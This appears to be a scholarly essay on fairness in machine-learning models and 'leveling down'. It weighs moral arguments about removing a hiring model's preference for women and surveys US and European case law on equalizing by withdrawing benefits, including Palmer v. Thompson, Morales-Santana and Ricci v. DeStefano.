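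Removing the women's advantage makes the model more accurate if the advantage is purely technical bias, such as a side effect of training with no connection to the job, but could make it less accurate if the advantage offsets measurement bias. Suppose the employer trained the model on appraisal scores out of 10, and managers score women half a point lower than equally good men. A cutoff of 7 for everyone then requires a woman to perform as well as a man who scores 7.5. A model that adds half a point to women's scores treats equally good workers equally, even though it fails a paired test. A model that adds a full point overcorrects, and a developer should remove only half a point.

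Weerts and colleagues accept a separate cutoff in such a case, as long as it is proportionate to the bias in the scores. But a gap in a paired test doesn't show which kind of bias produced it. To find out, an employer would have to check the appraisals against better evidence of how well people do the job.

An advantage could also offset life's bias by making up for opportunities that women were denied. Such an advantage makes the model less accurate at predicting how applicants would perform today, so anyone who wants to keep it needs a moral argument as well as better data.

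### Undeserved benefits

A simple argument for removing the women's advantage is that they never deserved it. They got extra interviews because of their names, so losing those interviews wrongs no one.

This is more convincing at 25/25 than at 20/20. The women didn't deserve preference over identical men, but they may still have deserved interviews. At 20/20, at least five women and at least five men who would do the job well don't get interviews.

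A change also isn't acceptable just because it moves people closer to what they deserve. Lippert-Rasmussen argues in *Is discrimination wrong because it is undeserved?* that wrongful discrimination sometimes does this. If the employer removed the bonus only from Muslim women, each of them would have a serious complaint even though she hadn't deserved the bonus.

The best objection to the argument is that people can depend on benefits they don't deserve. If the employer had advertised a preference for women, and a woman had turned down another offer because of it, she could fairly object to the employer suddenly dropping it. She would have a claim to some notice or a transition period, though probably not to a permanent preference. The applicants in our case have a weaker claim because nobody knew about the model's bias. At most, some of them relied on the interview rate it produced, for example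 by applying to this employer instead of another.

People who never relied on an advantage can still be worse off when they lose it. Lippert-Rasmussen (2020) describes an account of wrongful discrimination based on welfare, extra concern for people who are badly off, and desert, none of which reduces to the others. On such an account, whether a benefit was undeserved is only one consideration. Weerts and colleagues note that an interview is arguably worth more to an unemployed person than to an employed one. If the women who lose interviews are mostly unemployed and the men who gain them mostly have jobs, the change could do more harm than good, even though nobody had a right to the preference.

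### Scarce jobs and missed cancers

The case for taking away an advantage is stronger when someone else gets what the favored group loses. Weerts and colleagues contrast hiring for a fixed number of interviews, where an interview one group loses goes to another, with disease detection, where missing a cancer in one group does not help patients in the other.

They use a method from Hardt and colleagues, which equalizes true positive and false positive rates across groups, to show how pointless the medical loss can be. Changing a group's cutoff can't make the model better at distinguishing the group's sick members from its healthy ones. If the model is less accurate for one group at every cutoff, the method can equalize the rates only by choosing cutoffs at random for some patients in the other group.

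Suppose a model catches 80% of cancers in group A and 60% in group B, and wrongly flags 10% of healthy patients in both. A developer could bring A down to B's level by ignoring the model for a random 29% of A's patients and flagging one in ten of them at random instead. Group B gains nothing, and two patients in A with identical scans can get different results.

In hiring, interviews may be less scarce than jobs. Suppose the employer has ten jobs and everyone interviewed has an equal chance of getting one. If the employer interviews 30 women and 20 men, women can expect six of the jobs. If it interviews equal numbers, they can expect five, whether it interviews 20, 25 or 30 of each. Interviewing 20 of each is therefore leveling down if we count interviews, but a transfer from women to men if we count jobs. Interviewing 30 of each takes no interviews away from women, but they lose as many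 expected jobs as they do with 20 of each. An evaluation of the interview stage alone would not measure this loss.

Mittelstadt and colleagues accept some losses of this kind. They cite the legal scholar Deborah Brake on US college sports, where prestigious men's teams have received far more money than women's teams. Most colleges couldn't afford to fund every team at that level, so Brake would allow some leveling down "to find a baseline that is not based on male privilege." By contrast, giving women the vote didn't require taking it from men, and Mittelstadt and colleagues put the accuracy of cancer screening in the same category as voting.

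The objection to the argument from scarcity is that it shows only that somebody gains, not that they have the better claim or can make good use of what they get. Hertweck and colleagues describe ten people who each need five units of food to survive, but have only 40 units between them. If they divide the food equally, each gets four units and they all die, whereas an unequal division could save eight of them. The choice in hiring is rarely that stark, but transferring jobs to people who can't do them does little good.

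Mittelstadt and colleagues also point out that classifiers don't account for "how big the pie is", so people have to supply that information.

### Favor as a remedy

Affirmative action favors a disadvantaged group on purpose. According to *Post Hoc Interventions and Machine Bias*, measures such as quotas are sometimes meant to reduce unjust inequality of opportunity. If that goal can justify a quota, perhaps it can also justify a model's preference for women or Black candidates.

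Green (2022), in *Escaping the Impossibility of Fairness*, explains why equal treatment might not be enough. Formal equality requires a decision-maker to judge everyone by the same standard at the moment of the decision. A college that admits students only on grades and test scores satisfies formal equality, but if Black applicants attended worse schools, the college carries that inequality forward. Substantive equality also considers the social hierarchy that produced the difference. From that perspective, the employer's identical applications may come from people who faced very different obstacles.

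The legal philosopher Deborah Hellman has argued for a related duty not to compound past injustice by disadvantaging people because of facts that result from earlier wrongs against them. Lippert-Rasmussen, in *Using (Un)Fair Algorithms in an Unjust World*, is more skeptical and argues that some of this duty's appeal comes from a different duty. If there is such a duty, it would support the women only where their applications show the effects of discrimination, such as a gap in employment after an unfair dismissal, so it wouldn't support a bonus for every woman.

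The most serious objection is that nobody chose the model's preference, which emerged from training. When people design a remedy, they decide which injustice it addresses, who should benefit, how large it should be and when it should end, and others can challenge those decisions. The model's preference may also favor different people than a sensible remedy would. For instance, the models that Wang and colleagues tested penalized disabled candidates. They also gave women and Black candidates a smaller advantage if they had no work experience, although some of those without experience had probably had the fewest opportunities.

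Someone who judges policies by their results can reply that a benefit counts even if nobody intended it. Lippert-Rasmussen thinks discrimination is bad because of its consequences, and worse when the people it harms are worse off. Lippert-Rasmussen also notes that people who think inequality is bad in itself can't call all discrimination bad, since discriminating against the better off may reduce inequality. If policies are judged by their results, an accidental preference that helps people who need it is as good as a planned one with the same effects. But those effects still have to be good, and an accidental preference is less likely to be the right size and help the right people.

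The objection also weakens once an audit finds the preference, because the employer is then choosing whether to keep it, and someone can take responsibility for that choice. The employer might find that its human interviewers mark women down, and keep a bonus for women at the résumé stage that offsets this. Lippert-Rasmussen discusses a philanthropist who favors one group because others favor different groups by a similar amount, and who arguably still shows everyone equal concern. The employer's case is similar if the two biases cancel out, which it would have to check. Correcting the interviewers' bias would be better, if possible.

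Even a carefully designed preference can give interviews to women who did not suffer discrimination and deny them to men who have done nothing wrong. Defenders of affirmative action usually reply that equal treatment has innocent losers too, since it leaves people to bear the effects of past injustice.

### Motive and expression

Hellman argues that discrimination is wrong when it demeans people, treating them as having less moral worth than others. Whether an act demeans people depends on its social meaning, so it can be demeaning even if nobody intended an insult. This is another reason two changes that produce the same numbers can differ morally.

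Mittelstadt and colleagues describe two cases of leveling down, in which officials took something away from everybody. Jackson, Mississippi, closed its public swimming pools in response to an order to desegregate them. White residents lost their pools too, but the closure expressed contempt because it plainly showed that the city preferred no pools to shared ones. In Benton County, Oregon, officials faced a lawsuit over extending marriage to same-sex couples and stopped issuing marriage licenses to anyone until the dispute was settled. This decision did not express contempt, since it was temporary and was meant to support the same-sex couples, and Brake reports that gay and lesbian residents understood it that way.

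An employer's motives are harder to see. Suppose one employer checks its model for advantages to either sex and removes whatever it finds, while another looks for and removes only advantages to women. Both might end up at 25/25 in our example. But the second employer has shown that it minds unfairness to men more than unfairness to women, and a woman who learned of this would have a complaint against it that she wouldn't have against the first.

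Mittelstadt and colleagues suggest that a developer could level down as a protest, by making a model worse for the group it serves best. The model would then be harder to sell, which would give companies a reason to improve it for everyone. This might work in theory, but using the degraded model in the meantime would hurt people who had no part in the dispute. Refusing to release the model would put similar pressure on the company without giving anyone a deliberately worse diagnosis.

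One objection is that a person who is turned down for a job or whose cancer goes undiagnosed loses the same thing whatever the reason. Lippert-Rasmussen holds that discrimination is wrong because of its effects on people, not because it is disrespectful. Motive could still matter indirectly on that view, since people may suffer from learning that an employer held them in contempt.

The message a change sends also seems less relevant when nobody meant to send one and few people will learn of the change. Mittelstadt and colleagues think the vast majority of leveling down in machine learning is unintentional and invisible, but they still say it shows a lack of equal concern. That criticism seems fair when developers know a group could be losing and don't bother to check, but less fair when they make an honest mistake.

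### Disagreements that remain when the facts are settled

Suppose everyone agrees that the employer can hold only 50 interviews, that 25 people in each group would do the job well, that the women's advantage was an accident, and that the employer removed it out of respect for equal treatment. Hardly anyone would then defend 20/20, because it leaves ten interviews unused when capable applicants are available, but people could still disagree about 25/25.

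One disagreement is about responsibility. This employer didn't cause the obstacles that the women faced earlier in their careers. Someone who thinks it owes them only a fair assessment of their present abilities will be satisfied with 25/25, but someone who thinks it shares a duty to undo the effects of past discrimination will say that women are still seven interviews short. Neither more accurate data about the applicants nor a better debiasing method would resolve this.

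Another question is what to do when nobody has been wronged but somebody is worse off. If the women who lost interviews needed them more than the men who gained them, someone who cares mainly about welfare may regret the change, while someone who cares mainly about equal treatment will see it as simply a correction. Both can admit that the women lost something, but they disagree about whether that loss gives the employer a reason to act differently.

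Green would also question whether the interview decision is the right place to settle the matter. Green recommends reducing both the inequalities between people before a decision and the harm to those it goes against. For the employer's applicants, that might mean better access to training beforehand and more support for people who are out of work. Neither would show which baseline is correct, but the answer would matter less to the women and men who missed out on an interview.

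## When the law allows equality by taking a benefit away

A court that finds unlawful inequality has to order a remedy. If a statute unlawfully gives a benefit to women but not men, the court can extend the benefit to men or withdraw it from women. Either remedy makes the law equal. American courts have accepted both and have no settled rule for choosing between them. European courts usually extend the benefit at first but let legislatures and employers withdraw it later.

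### Jackson's swimming pools

*Palmer v. Thompson* (1971) is the best-known American case on withdrawing a benefit. According to the opinions published by Justia, the city of Jackson, Mississippi, had four public swimming pools for white residents and one for Black residents in 1962. After a federal court declared this segregation unconstitutional, the city integrated its parks, golf courses, auditoriums and zoo, but not its pools. It closed four of them and gave up its lease on the fifth, which the YMCA kept open, apparently for white people only. Black residents sued to have the pools reopened.

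The plaintiffs lost by five votes to four. Justice Hugo Black, writing for the majority, held that the city had no constitutional duty to run pools and had closed them to Black and white residents alike. The plaintiffs argued that the city's real motive was opposition to integration. Black conceded that some evidence supported this, but saw substantial evidence that the council thought integrated pools would be unsafe and lose money. He also held that a bad motive alone couldn't make a law unconstitutional. He reasoned that judges can't easily tell why a group of legislators voted as they did, and that if a court struck down the closure for its motive, the council could pass it again for a better reason.

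Justice Byron White argued in dissent that the closure didn't affect the races equally. Residents of both races lost somewhere to swim, but the city had also officially told Black residents that they were unfit to share a pool with white people. It had taught them that "the price of protest is high", as a lower-court judge put it, because anyone who challenged segregation in future risked losing the facility altogether. The majority gave this argument little weight because Jackson had integrated its other public facilities.

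The size of the loss depends on the baseline. Compared with the segregated system, white residents lost four public pools and Black residents lost one, so by a simple count white residents lost more. If the baseline is instead a lawful system in which the city kept its pools open to everyone, each group lost all five. Neither count includes the insult to Black residents of the city closing its pools rather than integrating them.

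Eisenberg (1986), in *Palmer v. Thompson 402 U.S. 217 (1971)*, notes that two Supreme Court decisions of 1976 and 1977 undermined Black's view of motive. The Court has never overruled *Palmer*, but a city that closed its pools today would probably lose if the plaintiffs could prove that it did so to avoid integration.

### Suing when the only remedy may be withdrawal

If a court may withdraw a benefit, a plaintiff can win a discrimination case and get nothing. *Heckler v. Mathews* (1984) raised the question of whether such a plaintiff has standing to sue in federal court. Standing requires an injury that a favorable ruling would probably redress.

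The case was about Social Security benefits for the spouses of retired workers. According to the opinion on Justia, a husband used to qualify only if he could prove that his wife provided half of his support, but a wife needed no such proof. The Supreme Court struck down this test for widowers in 1977, and Congress then repealed it for husbands as well. To limit the cost, Congress began subtracting people's government pensions from their spousal benefits. For five years, it exempted people close to retirement who qualified under the old rules, including the support test for men. Congress also provided that if a court struck down the exemption, nobody would get it.

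Robert Mathews was a retired postal worker who didn't depend on his wife financially. He qualified for $153.30 a month in spousal benefits, but his $573 pension canceled them out. A woman in his position would have received both. If he won his lawsuit, the clause would take the exception away from women and still leave him with no spousal benefit. A trial judge called the clause an "adroit attempt" to discourage lawsuits, struck it down and ordered full payment.

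The Supreme Court unanimously held that Mathews could sue even if the clause was valid. He had a right to equal treatment, not to a particular sum of money. Treating people as less worthy because of their sex injures them even when they lose no money, and withdrawing the benefit from women would end that injury. The Court traced this idea to a 1931 opinion by Justice Louis Brandeis, who wrote that a court can achieve equal treatment by withdrawing a benefit or extending it.

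The Court then upheld the exception, so it never had to withdraw anything. Many people had planned their retirement around the old rules, and the Court held that protecting them for five years justified treating men and women differently. Women covered by the exception kept both payments, and Mathews got nothing. Thomas's *Leveling Down Gender Equality* lists the case as one in which Congress equalized benefits by reducing women's. That describes what happened to women who retired after the five years, but not the result of the lawsuit.

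### The residence rule for unwed mothers

The Court did withdraw a benefit in *Sessions v. Morales-Santana* (2017). Luis Ramón Morales-Santana was born in the Dominican Republic in 1962 to a Dominican mother and an American father who weren't married. Under the law at the time, his father could pass on citizenship only if he had lived in the United States for ten years before the birth, at least five of them after the age of fourteen. He was 20 days short of the five years. An unwed American mother needed only one year in the country. When the government tried to deport Morales-Santana after he was convicted of several crimes, he argued that the law had discriminated against his father.

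The Court agreed. In her majority opinion in *Sessions v. Morales-Santana*, Ginsburg (2017) traced the difference to an old assumption that an unwed mother is her child's natural and sole guardian. But the Court refused to extend the one-year rule to fathers. When the case returned to the Second Circuit, that court noted in *Morales-Santana v. Sessions* (2017) that the justices had affirmed its earlier judgment in part and reversed it in part.

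Ginsburg withdrew the benefit because it was an exception to the general rule. In most earlier cases, Congress had given a benefit to people in general and left one group out, so striking down the exclusion extended the benefit. Here the general rule was the longer requirement, which also applied to married couples. Giving unwed fathers the one-year rule would have made citizenship harder to get for the children of married couples than for those of unmarried couples, and Ginsburg doubted Congress would have wanted that.

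By then Congress had cut the general requirement from ten years to five. Justia's summary of the decision, *Sessions v. Morales-Santana* (2017), explains that the five-year rule would apply prospectively to the children of unwed mothers until Congress acted. *The Discrete Charm of Leveling Down* (Huq, 2022) mistakenly says the Court extended a ten-year rule.

This was leveling down in the strict sense. Morales-Santana didn't become a citizen, and neither did anyone else in his position. Children born abroad after the decision no longer became citizens at birth if their unwed American mother had spent at least one year but less than five in the United States. Thomas points out that a law passed in 2000 reduces the loss for children who come to live in the country with their American parent before they turn 18.

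Justices Clarence Thomas and Samuel Alito thought the Court shouldn't have ruled on the discrimination claim, since Morales-Santana couldn't get citizenship either way. Ginsburg, quoting *Heckler*, answered that discrimination does harm by perpetuating stereotypes. Her answer is a reasonable defense of deciding the case, but it doesn't settle which remedy to choose, because extending the one-year rule would also have removed the stereotype from the law.

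### Wages that employers may not cut

Under the Equal Pay Act of 1963, an employer that unlawfully pays one sex less than the other for equal work may not fix the violation by cutting anyone's wages. If a company unlawfully pays men $30 an hour and women $25 for equal work, it must raise the women's pay to $30.

Thomas contrasts this with the BBC, which isn't subject to the Act. After reports that it paid female editors much less than male ones, it cut the pay of some men. The cuts didn't raise the women's pay, and they gave the men a reason to resent the women who had complained. The American rule instead makes the employer pay for its own discrimination. This is possible because an employer can usually spend more on wages, at least for a while, whereas a fixed number of jobs can't grow.

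The ban only prevents wage cuts made to comply. It doesn't guarantee anyone a raise afterwards, so an employer that has brought the women up to $30 could keep everyone at that wage for years.

### The European rule

The Court of Justice of the European Union reached a similar result on pay in *Defrenne v. Sabena* (1976). Gabrielle Defrenne, a flight attendant for the Belgian airline Sabena, earned less than men doing the same job. The treaty that founded the European Economic Community required equal pay, and the Court held that workers could enforce this directly in national courts. It rejected the objection that employers could comply without raising the lower wage, because the treaty was meant to improve working conditions. The Court was worried about the cost of old claims, so it allowed back pay for periods before the judgment only to people who had already brought a claim.

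*Smith v. Avdel Systems* (1994) showed that this protection for the favored group is temporary. Avdel's pension plan let women retire on a full pension at 60 and men at 65. On May 17, 1990, the Court had ruled in *Barber* that such unequal pension ages were unlawful. In response, Avdel raised the women's age to 65 from July 1, 1991, and applied the change to pension rights that women had already earned. The Court divided each worker's service into three periods.

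| When the employee worked | Pension age for men | Pension age for women |
|---|---|---|
| Before May 17, 1990 | 65 | 60 |
| May 17, 1990 to June 30, 1991 | 60 | 60 |
| From July 1, 1991 | 65 | 65 |

For the earliest period, the Court generally didn't require equality, so Avdel had no justification for taking anything from women. In the middle period, discrimination was unlawful but Avdel hadn't yet changed its rules, so men were entitled to what women had. Once Avdel adopted an equal rule, European law didn't prevent it from choosing the worse age for everyone. The Court also barred Avdel from softening the change for women with transitional arrangements for future service, since these would have continued the discrimination. The US Supreme Court had approved such an arrangement in *Heckler*.

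Insurance prices are harder to equalize by giving everyone the better rate. Insurers in many countries charged young women less than young men for car insurance because the women had fewer and cheaper accidents. But women often got smaller annual payments from a pension annuity because they tend to live longer. A European directive allowed countries to permit such differences where statistics supported them. In *Test-Achats* (2011), a case brought by a Belgian consumer group, the Court struck down this permission because it had no time limit. It gave insurers until December 21, 2012, to adapt.

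The Court didn't say what the new prices should be. Suppose an insurer has equal numbers of male and female drivers, and each man costs it an average of €600 a year and each woman €400. It can break even by charging everyone €500, which raises the women's price and lowers the men's. If it charged everyone €400, it would lose €200 per man. Equal pricing is therefore likely to shift money from one sex to the other, in a direction that depends on the product. Women tend to lose on car insurance and gain on annuities.

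*Cresco Investigation v. Achatzi* (2019) explains what should happen while an unequal law is still in force. Austria made Good Friday a paid holiday only for members of four Christian churches, and those who worked that day got extra pay. Markus Achatzi, who belonged to none of them, worked on Good Friday in 2015 and claimed the extra €109.09. The Court held that the law discriminated by religion. Until Austria changed it, employers had to give the paid holiday to any other worker who asked in advance, or the extra pay for working that day if they refused the request.

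Austria changed the law within months, abolishing the special Good Friday holiday and letting each worker choose one day of their existing annual leave as a "personal holiday". Members of the four churches therefore lost a paid day off, and other workers gained only more control over a day they already had.

So European law, like American law, can let a government equalize by taking a benefit away. The two differ mainly in what happens until the legislature acts. Under *Cresco*, the excluded group gets the benefit in the meantime, so a government that wants to save money has to take it away openly. Under *Morales-Santana*, the favored group loses the benefit right away, and for people without much political influence that loss may well be permanent. Huq thought Congress was unlikely to restore the one-year rule, since the children affected have no representation and no wealthy lobby.

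### Is withdrawal a remedy at all?

The strongest practical complaint about withdrawing a benefit is that it discourages people from suing. Justice Neil Gorsuch made this complaint in *Barr v. American Association of Political Consultants* (2020). Congress had banned most automated calls to cellphones but later exempted calls to collect debts owed to or guaranteed by the government. Political consultants who wanted to make automated calls argued that the exemption favored some kinds of speech over others. They won, but the Court's remedy was to ban the debt-collection calls too. Gorsuch asked what the point was of a long legal battle "if the prize for winning is no relief at all".

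Huq doubts that leveling down would stop people from suing. Few people harmed by officials sue anyway, and many equality cases come from organizations pursuing a cause. For example, people have challenged affirmative action at universities that would have rejected them regardless. Huq's argument probably holds for big constitutional cases, but a person facing deportation has much less reason to spend years in court for a principle, and individuals have the most at stake in cases like that.

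Brake (2004), in *When Equality Leaves Everyone Worse Off*, objects that courts treat equality as a matter of whether people get the same amount, and so miss what taking a benefit away means to the people involved. In one of Brake's examples, a high school on a Native American reservation unlawfully kept a pregnant student, Elisa Cazares, out of its chapter of the National Honor Society, and then abolished the chapter. This made the students formally equal, but Cazares still didn't get the honor, and her classmates could blame her for losing theirs. Brake would ask what taking a benefit away expresses, and whether it is compatible with equal concern for everyone affected.

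Thomas goes further, favoring a strong presumption that courts should extend benefits in sex-discrimination cases. Thomas argues that the Constitution guarantees equal *protection*, which means more than identical treatment, and that a right without a meaningful remedy has little value. Under this presumption, a court could withdraw a benefit only if extending it would unduly burden the defendant or third parties.

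Seidman (2020), in *The Ratchet Wreck*, disagrees on one important point, arguing that an equality rule loses its meaning unless benefits can be withdrawn. Suppose a city wrongly gives one company a tax break. If equality always required extending the benefit, every similar company could claim the same break, and the right to equal treatment would become a right to the best treatment the government gives anyone. The city could also never correct an overly generous benefit once someone proved it unequal. Yet Seidman agrees that withdrawal seems irrational, because it makes some people worse off and arguably helps nobody.

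Brake and Seidman disagree less than they seem to. A rule can generally allow a benefit to be withdrawn but forbid withdrawal that preserves the original insult. The city could end the company's tax break without demeaning anyone, whereas closing Jackson's pools did demean people.

### How courts should choose

Seidman finds that the Supreme Court has at various times held or implied that courts must extend a benefit, that they must withdraw it, that they may do either, and that they should guess which remedy Congress would have preferred. In the most perverse cases, the Court has rejected a claim entirely because a judge could in theory have withdrawn the benefit, leaving the inequality in place. Seidman blames the confusion on the justices' failure to agree about what equality is for.

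The Court most often claims to follow the legislature's wishes. In *Heckler*, the Court repeated an earlier statement that extension is ordinarily the proper course, but told judges to consider how committed the legislature was to the rest of the law and how much extension would disrupt it. Huq thinks the legislature rarely has any relevant wishes, because legislators seldom consider what should happen if a court finds two of their rules unequal. A judge also cannot simply remove the faulty provision, because the fault lies in the difference between the two rules. Either a one-year or a five-year requirement would be valid if it applied to everyone.

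Huq would start from the purpose of equality, and offers two purposes that could support withdrawing a benefit. One is to stop small groups from getting special treatment that shields them from the rules everyone else follows. Huq doesn't find this convincing for race in America, but thinks it works better when a state favors local businesses over those from other states. The other purpose is to end the subordination of groups such as Black Americans. Wealthier, mostly white districts can use zoning and local school funding to keep good schools largely for themselves. A court could break up that arrangement even if the best schools got worse.

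Huq calls the school example leveling down, but by the strict definition used here it is a transfer, because children in poorer districts would gain money or places. The example therefore supports taking an advantage away when someone else can use it, but it does little to justify *Morales-Santana*, where nobody else could use the advantage that was taken away.

*Barr* is harder to classify because whether a withdrawal helps nobody depends on who counts as affected. Among callers, the ruling was leveling down, since debt collectors lost their exemption and the consultants gained nothing. But the people who would have received the calls were better off, and Justice Brett Kavanaugh pointed out that extending the exemption would have exposed tens of millions of them to constant robocalls.

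As a compromise, Huq also suggests giving the benefit to the person who won the case and withdrawing it for everyone else in future. Morales-Santana would have become a citizen, and later families would have faced the five-year rule. This would reward people for suing, with little downside. Huq argues that later claimants couldn't complain, because they would live under an equal law. But other people born before 2017 to unwed American fathers had lived under the same discriminatory rule as Morales-Santana, and they would get nothing merely because he sued first.

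### What makes a withdrawal lawful or suspect

Motive matters more now than it did in *Palmer*, but it can be hard to separate from cost. In that case, a justice asked the plaintiffs' lawyer whether Jackson would have to keep its pools open forever, no matter how much money they lost. The lawyer said the city could close them for purely economic reasons, but not if racial hostility had caused the losses. That seems right, since otherwise white residents could close a pool by refusing to share it. Judges can also look at what happens after a government withdraws a benefit. When Prince Edward County, Virginia, closed its public schools to avoid integration, the state and county helped pay for private schools that admitted only white children. The Supreme Court struck down that arrangement in 1964.

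A withdrawal is also more suspect when the government owes the benefit to everyone. Huq notes that a court couldn't respond to the exclusion of women from juries by excluding men as well, because trials need jurors. No one has a constitutional right to a municipal pool, and Justice Harry Blackmun, who voted with the majority in *Palmer*, called pools "nice-to-have but not essential". White thought this distinction irrelevant, since a city that provides any service has to provide it without discrimination. His argument works well against a city acting out of prejudice, but the distinction still matters when the motive is innocent, because a city short of money may close a pool but may not cancel an election.

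People's reliance on a benefit can justify delaying its withdrawal. *Heckler* allowed this for workers near retirement, though the Court warned that a government couldn't keep an unconstitutional scheme for too long or protect unreasonable expectations. Reliance can also count against extending a benefit to the excluded group. If a court makes alimony available to husbands as well as wives, women who divorced under the old law could owe money they had never planned for.

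Withdrawing a benefit is easiest to defend when the change applies only to the future. Withdrawing it retroactively means taking back money people have spent or rights they have earned, as Avdel tried to do with its pensions. In the 1931 case that *Heckler* cites, Iowa officials had taxed some banks more heavily than their competitors. Brandeis accepted that the state could have cured the inequality by promptly collecting the missing tax from the competitors. It hadn't done so, and the banks that had overpaid got refunds without having to wait for it to try.

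## How the law treats an algorithm that favors a group, and its correction

The hiring model in the earlier example selects 30 of 100 women and 20 of 100 men for interviews, although each woman's application matches one of the men's except for the name. Under US law, rejected men could sue the employer over the model, and the women could sue too if the employer corrects it in the wrong way.

The main statute is Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which bans employment discrimination based on race, color, religion, sex or national origin. It allows two kinds of claim.

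### Disparate treatment and disparate impact

Disparate treatment means treating someone worse because of a protected trait, and the person suing has to show a discriminatory intent or motive. Disparate impact means using a neutral rule that burdens one group more than another, whatever the employer intended. The Supreme Court recognized disparate impact in *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971). The company required a diploma and passing test scores, which disproportionately ruled out Black workers, and it couldn't show that these requirements were related to the jobs.

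Congress wrote disparate impact into Title VII in 1991. *Audits Under Resource, Data, and Access Constraints* (2025) describes the three steps of a typical case:

1. The applicants show that a practice leads to different outcomes for different groups.
2. The employer can answer that the practice is job-related and necessary for the business.
3. The applicants can still win by showing that a less discriminatory alternative would serve the employer's needs.

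In the example, men's selection rate is 67% of women's, which fails the four-fifths rule. But courts treat that rule as a rough guide and usually look for a statistically significant gap, often at least two standard deviations. The gap is about 1.6 standard deviations with 100 applicants of each sex, but it would be more than five with 1,000 of each and the same rates. So a small employer might escape this kind of claim even if its model is as biased as a large employer's.

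If the men got past the first step, the employer would probably lose at the second, because an applicant's first name has nothing to do with the job. It is less certain that men can bring such a claim at all. The statute refers to impact on the basis of sex without specifying which sex, but the Supreme Court has sometimes described the theory as protecting minorities.

Disparate treatment seems the more natural claim, since only the name differed. In *Bostock v. Clayton County* (2020), the Supreme Court suggested finding the cause of a decision by changing one thing at a time and seeing whether the outcome changes, as a paired test does.

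Kim objects in *Race-Aware Algorithms* (2022) that this method suits human decision-makers but not algorithms, which have no agency. Kim would instead ask what the people who built the algorithm decided and why. Under that approach, the men could struggle to prove intent if training produced the preference for women by accident. Their case would probably be stronger if an audit revealed the preference and the employer kept using the model anyway.

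### The same standard for every group

Title VII protects "any individual", so men can sue for sex discrimination and white people for race discrimination. Until recently, though, some federal courts made it harder for them.

Marlean Ames, a heterosexual woman, worked for the Ohio Department of Youth Services. In 2019 the department turned her down for a promotion and then demoted her. It gave the promotion to a gay woman and Ames's old job to a gay man. Ames sued, but the appeals court required plaintiffs from majority groups to also show "background circumstances" suggesting that their employer was the unusual one that discriminates against the majority. She could have done this with statistics, for example, or by showing that gay people had made the decision. Five federal appeals courts used this rule and seven didn't.

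In June 2025, the Supreme Court unanimously rejected the rule. Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson wrote that the statute "draws no distinctions between majority-group plaintiffs and minority-group plaintiffs". The Court sent the case back to the lower courts without deciding whether the department had discriminated against Ames.

The decision matters for AI hiring because many language models favor women and Black candidates, so the applicants with a complaint may be male or white. They now need the same evidence as anyone else. Like a parity metric, the statute gives the same result if the two groups are swapped.

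A Harvard Law Review comment, *Ames v. Ohio Department of Youth Services* (2025), argues that this symmetry moves Title VII further from its original purpose of improving the position of historically oppressed groups. It also suggests that Jackson, by citing *Griggs* as a case about protecting everyone equally, may have made disparate impact easier to defend against a constitutional challenge.

An employer might try to defend the model's preference as affirmative action. In *United Steelworkers v. Weber* (1979), the Supreme Court allowed a company to reserve half the places in a training program for Black workers, who held under 2% of its skilled jobs but made up 39% of the local workforce. The Court stressed that the plan was temporary, aimed to break down old patterns of segregation, and didn't bar white workers from advancing. It approved a similar plan for women in 1987. A preference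 that emerged from a model's training has no stated purpose or end date, so it would be hard to defend on these grounds. The precedents may also be vulnerable, since the Court has become much more hostile to racial preferences.

### Different cutoffs for different groups

The most accurate way for the employer to close the gap is usually to give each group its own cutoff, but Title VII forbids this for employment tests. Under the U.S. Code's *Unlawful employment practices* (1995), employers may not adjust scores, use different cutoffs or otherwise alter the results of such tests because of a trait that Title VII protects.

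Congress added the ban in 1991 to stop race-norming, which meant ranking each applicant's test score only against the scores of others of the same race. Public employment offices had adjusted scores this way on an aptitude test on which minority applicants scored lower on average. Congress passed the ban even though a committee of the National Academies had recommended that score adjustments continue in some form.

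A model that reads résumés may not count as an employment test, because applicants don't answer questions or perform tasks for it. Kim raises this possibility but doubts it would help an employer much, since courts would probably still treat separate cutoffs as a quota. One-sided debiasing, which changes decisions only for the disfavored group, has the same problem, because it requires the employer to treat applicants differently by group.

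### Throwing out the results

The employer could instead discard the model's selections and start again. The leading case on this is *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), which the Supreme Court decided five to four.

New Haven, Connecticut, gave its firefighters written and oral exams for promotion to lieutenant and captain. On the captain exam, 64% of white candidates passed, compared with 37.5% of Black and Hispanic candidates. On the lieutenant exam, the pass rates were 58.1% for white, 31.6% for Black and 20% for Hispanic candidates. None of the top scorers eligible for the vacant posts were Black. The city feared a disparate impact lawsuit, so it threw out the results and promoted nobody. Firefighters who had done well then sued for disparate treatment.

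This was leveling down, at least at first, because the successful candidates lost their chance of promotion and no Black firefighter was promoted. The trial judge saw no discrimination, partly because "the result was the same for all". The Supreme Court disagreed. It found the city's decision race-based because the city had acted on the grounds that too many of the top scorers were white, even though the decision applied to everyone and was well-meant.

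The Court reasoned that if an employer may not rescore a test by race, it certainly may not discard the whole test to get a better racial balance. The one exception is when the employer has a "strong basis in evidence" for believing that it would otherwise be liable for disparate impact. The gap in pass rates wasn't enough, although it was far larger than the four-fifths rule allows. New Haven also needed strong evidence that the exams weren't job-related or that it had refused a better alternative.

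*Palmer v. Thompson* had accepted a similar argument, allowing Jackson to close its swimming pools because the closure treated everyone alike. But *Palmer* was a constitutional case, and the residents had no right to a pool. In *Ricci*, a statute protected the firefighters from losing job opportunities because of race, and many had spent months studying, at considerable expense, for an exam whose rules the city had already announced.

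If an employer has already sent invitations, canceling ten women's interviews because the list contains too many women would look much like New Haven's decision, which the Supreme Court held unlawful in *Ricci*. The employer would be in a stronger position if it canceled them because the model had scored identical applications differently, since the list itself would then be the product of discrimination. *Ricci* didn't involve that situation. If the employer can hold more interviews, a safer course would be to keep the invitations and re-screen the rejected applicants with names removed, using the standard the invited women met. This would give 30 women and 30 men an interview.

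### Whether the favored group was entitled to the old model

In *Ricci*, the Court left employers free to consider race when designing a test, as long as they do so before anyone takes it and aim to give everyone a fair opportunity. How far this freedom extends to debiasing an algorithm is disputed.

In *Affirmative Algorithms* (2020), Ho and Xiang warn that courts will probably see many fairness methods as "algorithmic affirmative action", which could violate the constitutional guarantee of equal protection. Jason Bent's *Is Algorithmic Affirmative Action Legal* (2020) takes a similar view under Title VII. Both papers look for ways to justify the methods.

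Kim thinks they concede too much, because a court should ask whether a correction is discrimination at all before asking whether it is justified. Suppose managers gave Black employees lower ratings than equally productive white employees, and a developer removes those ratings from the training data. White applicants may now be less likely to get a job, but they had no right to "a model that gives them an unfair advantage".

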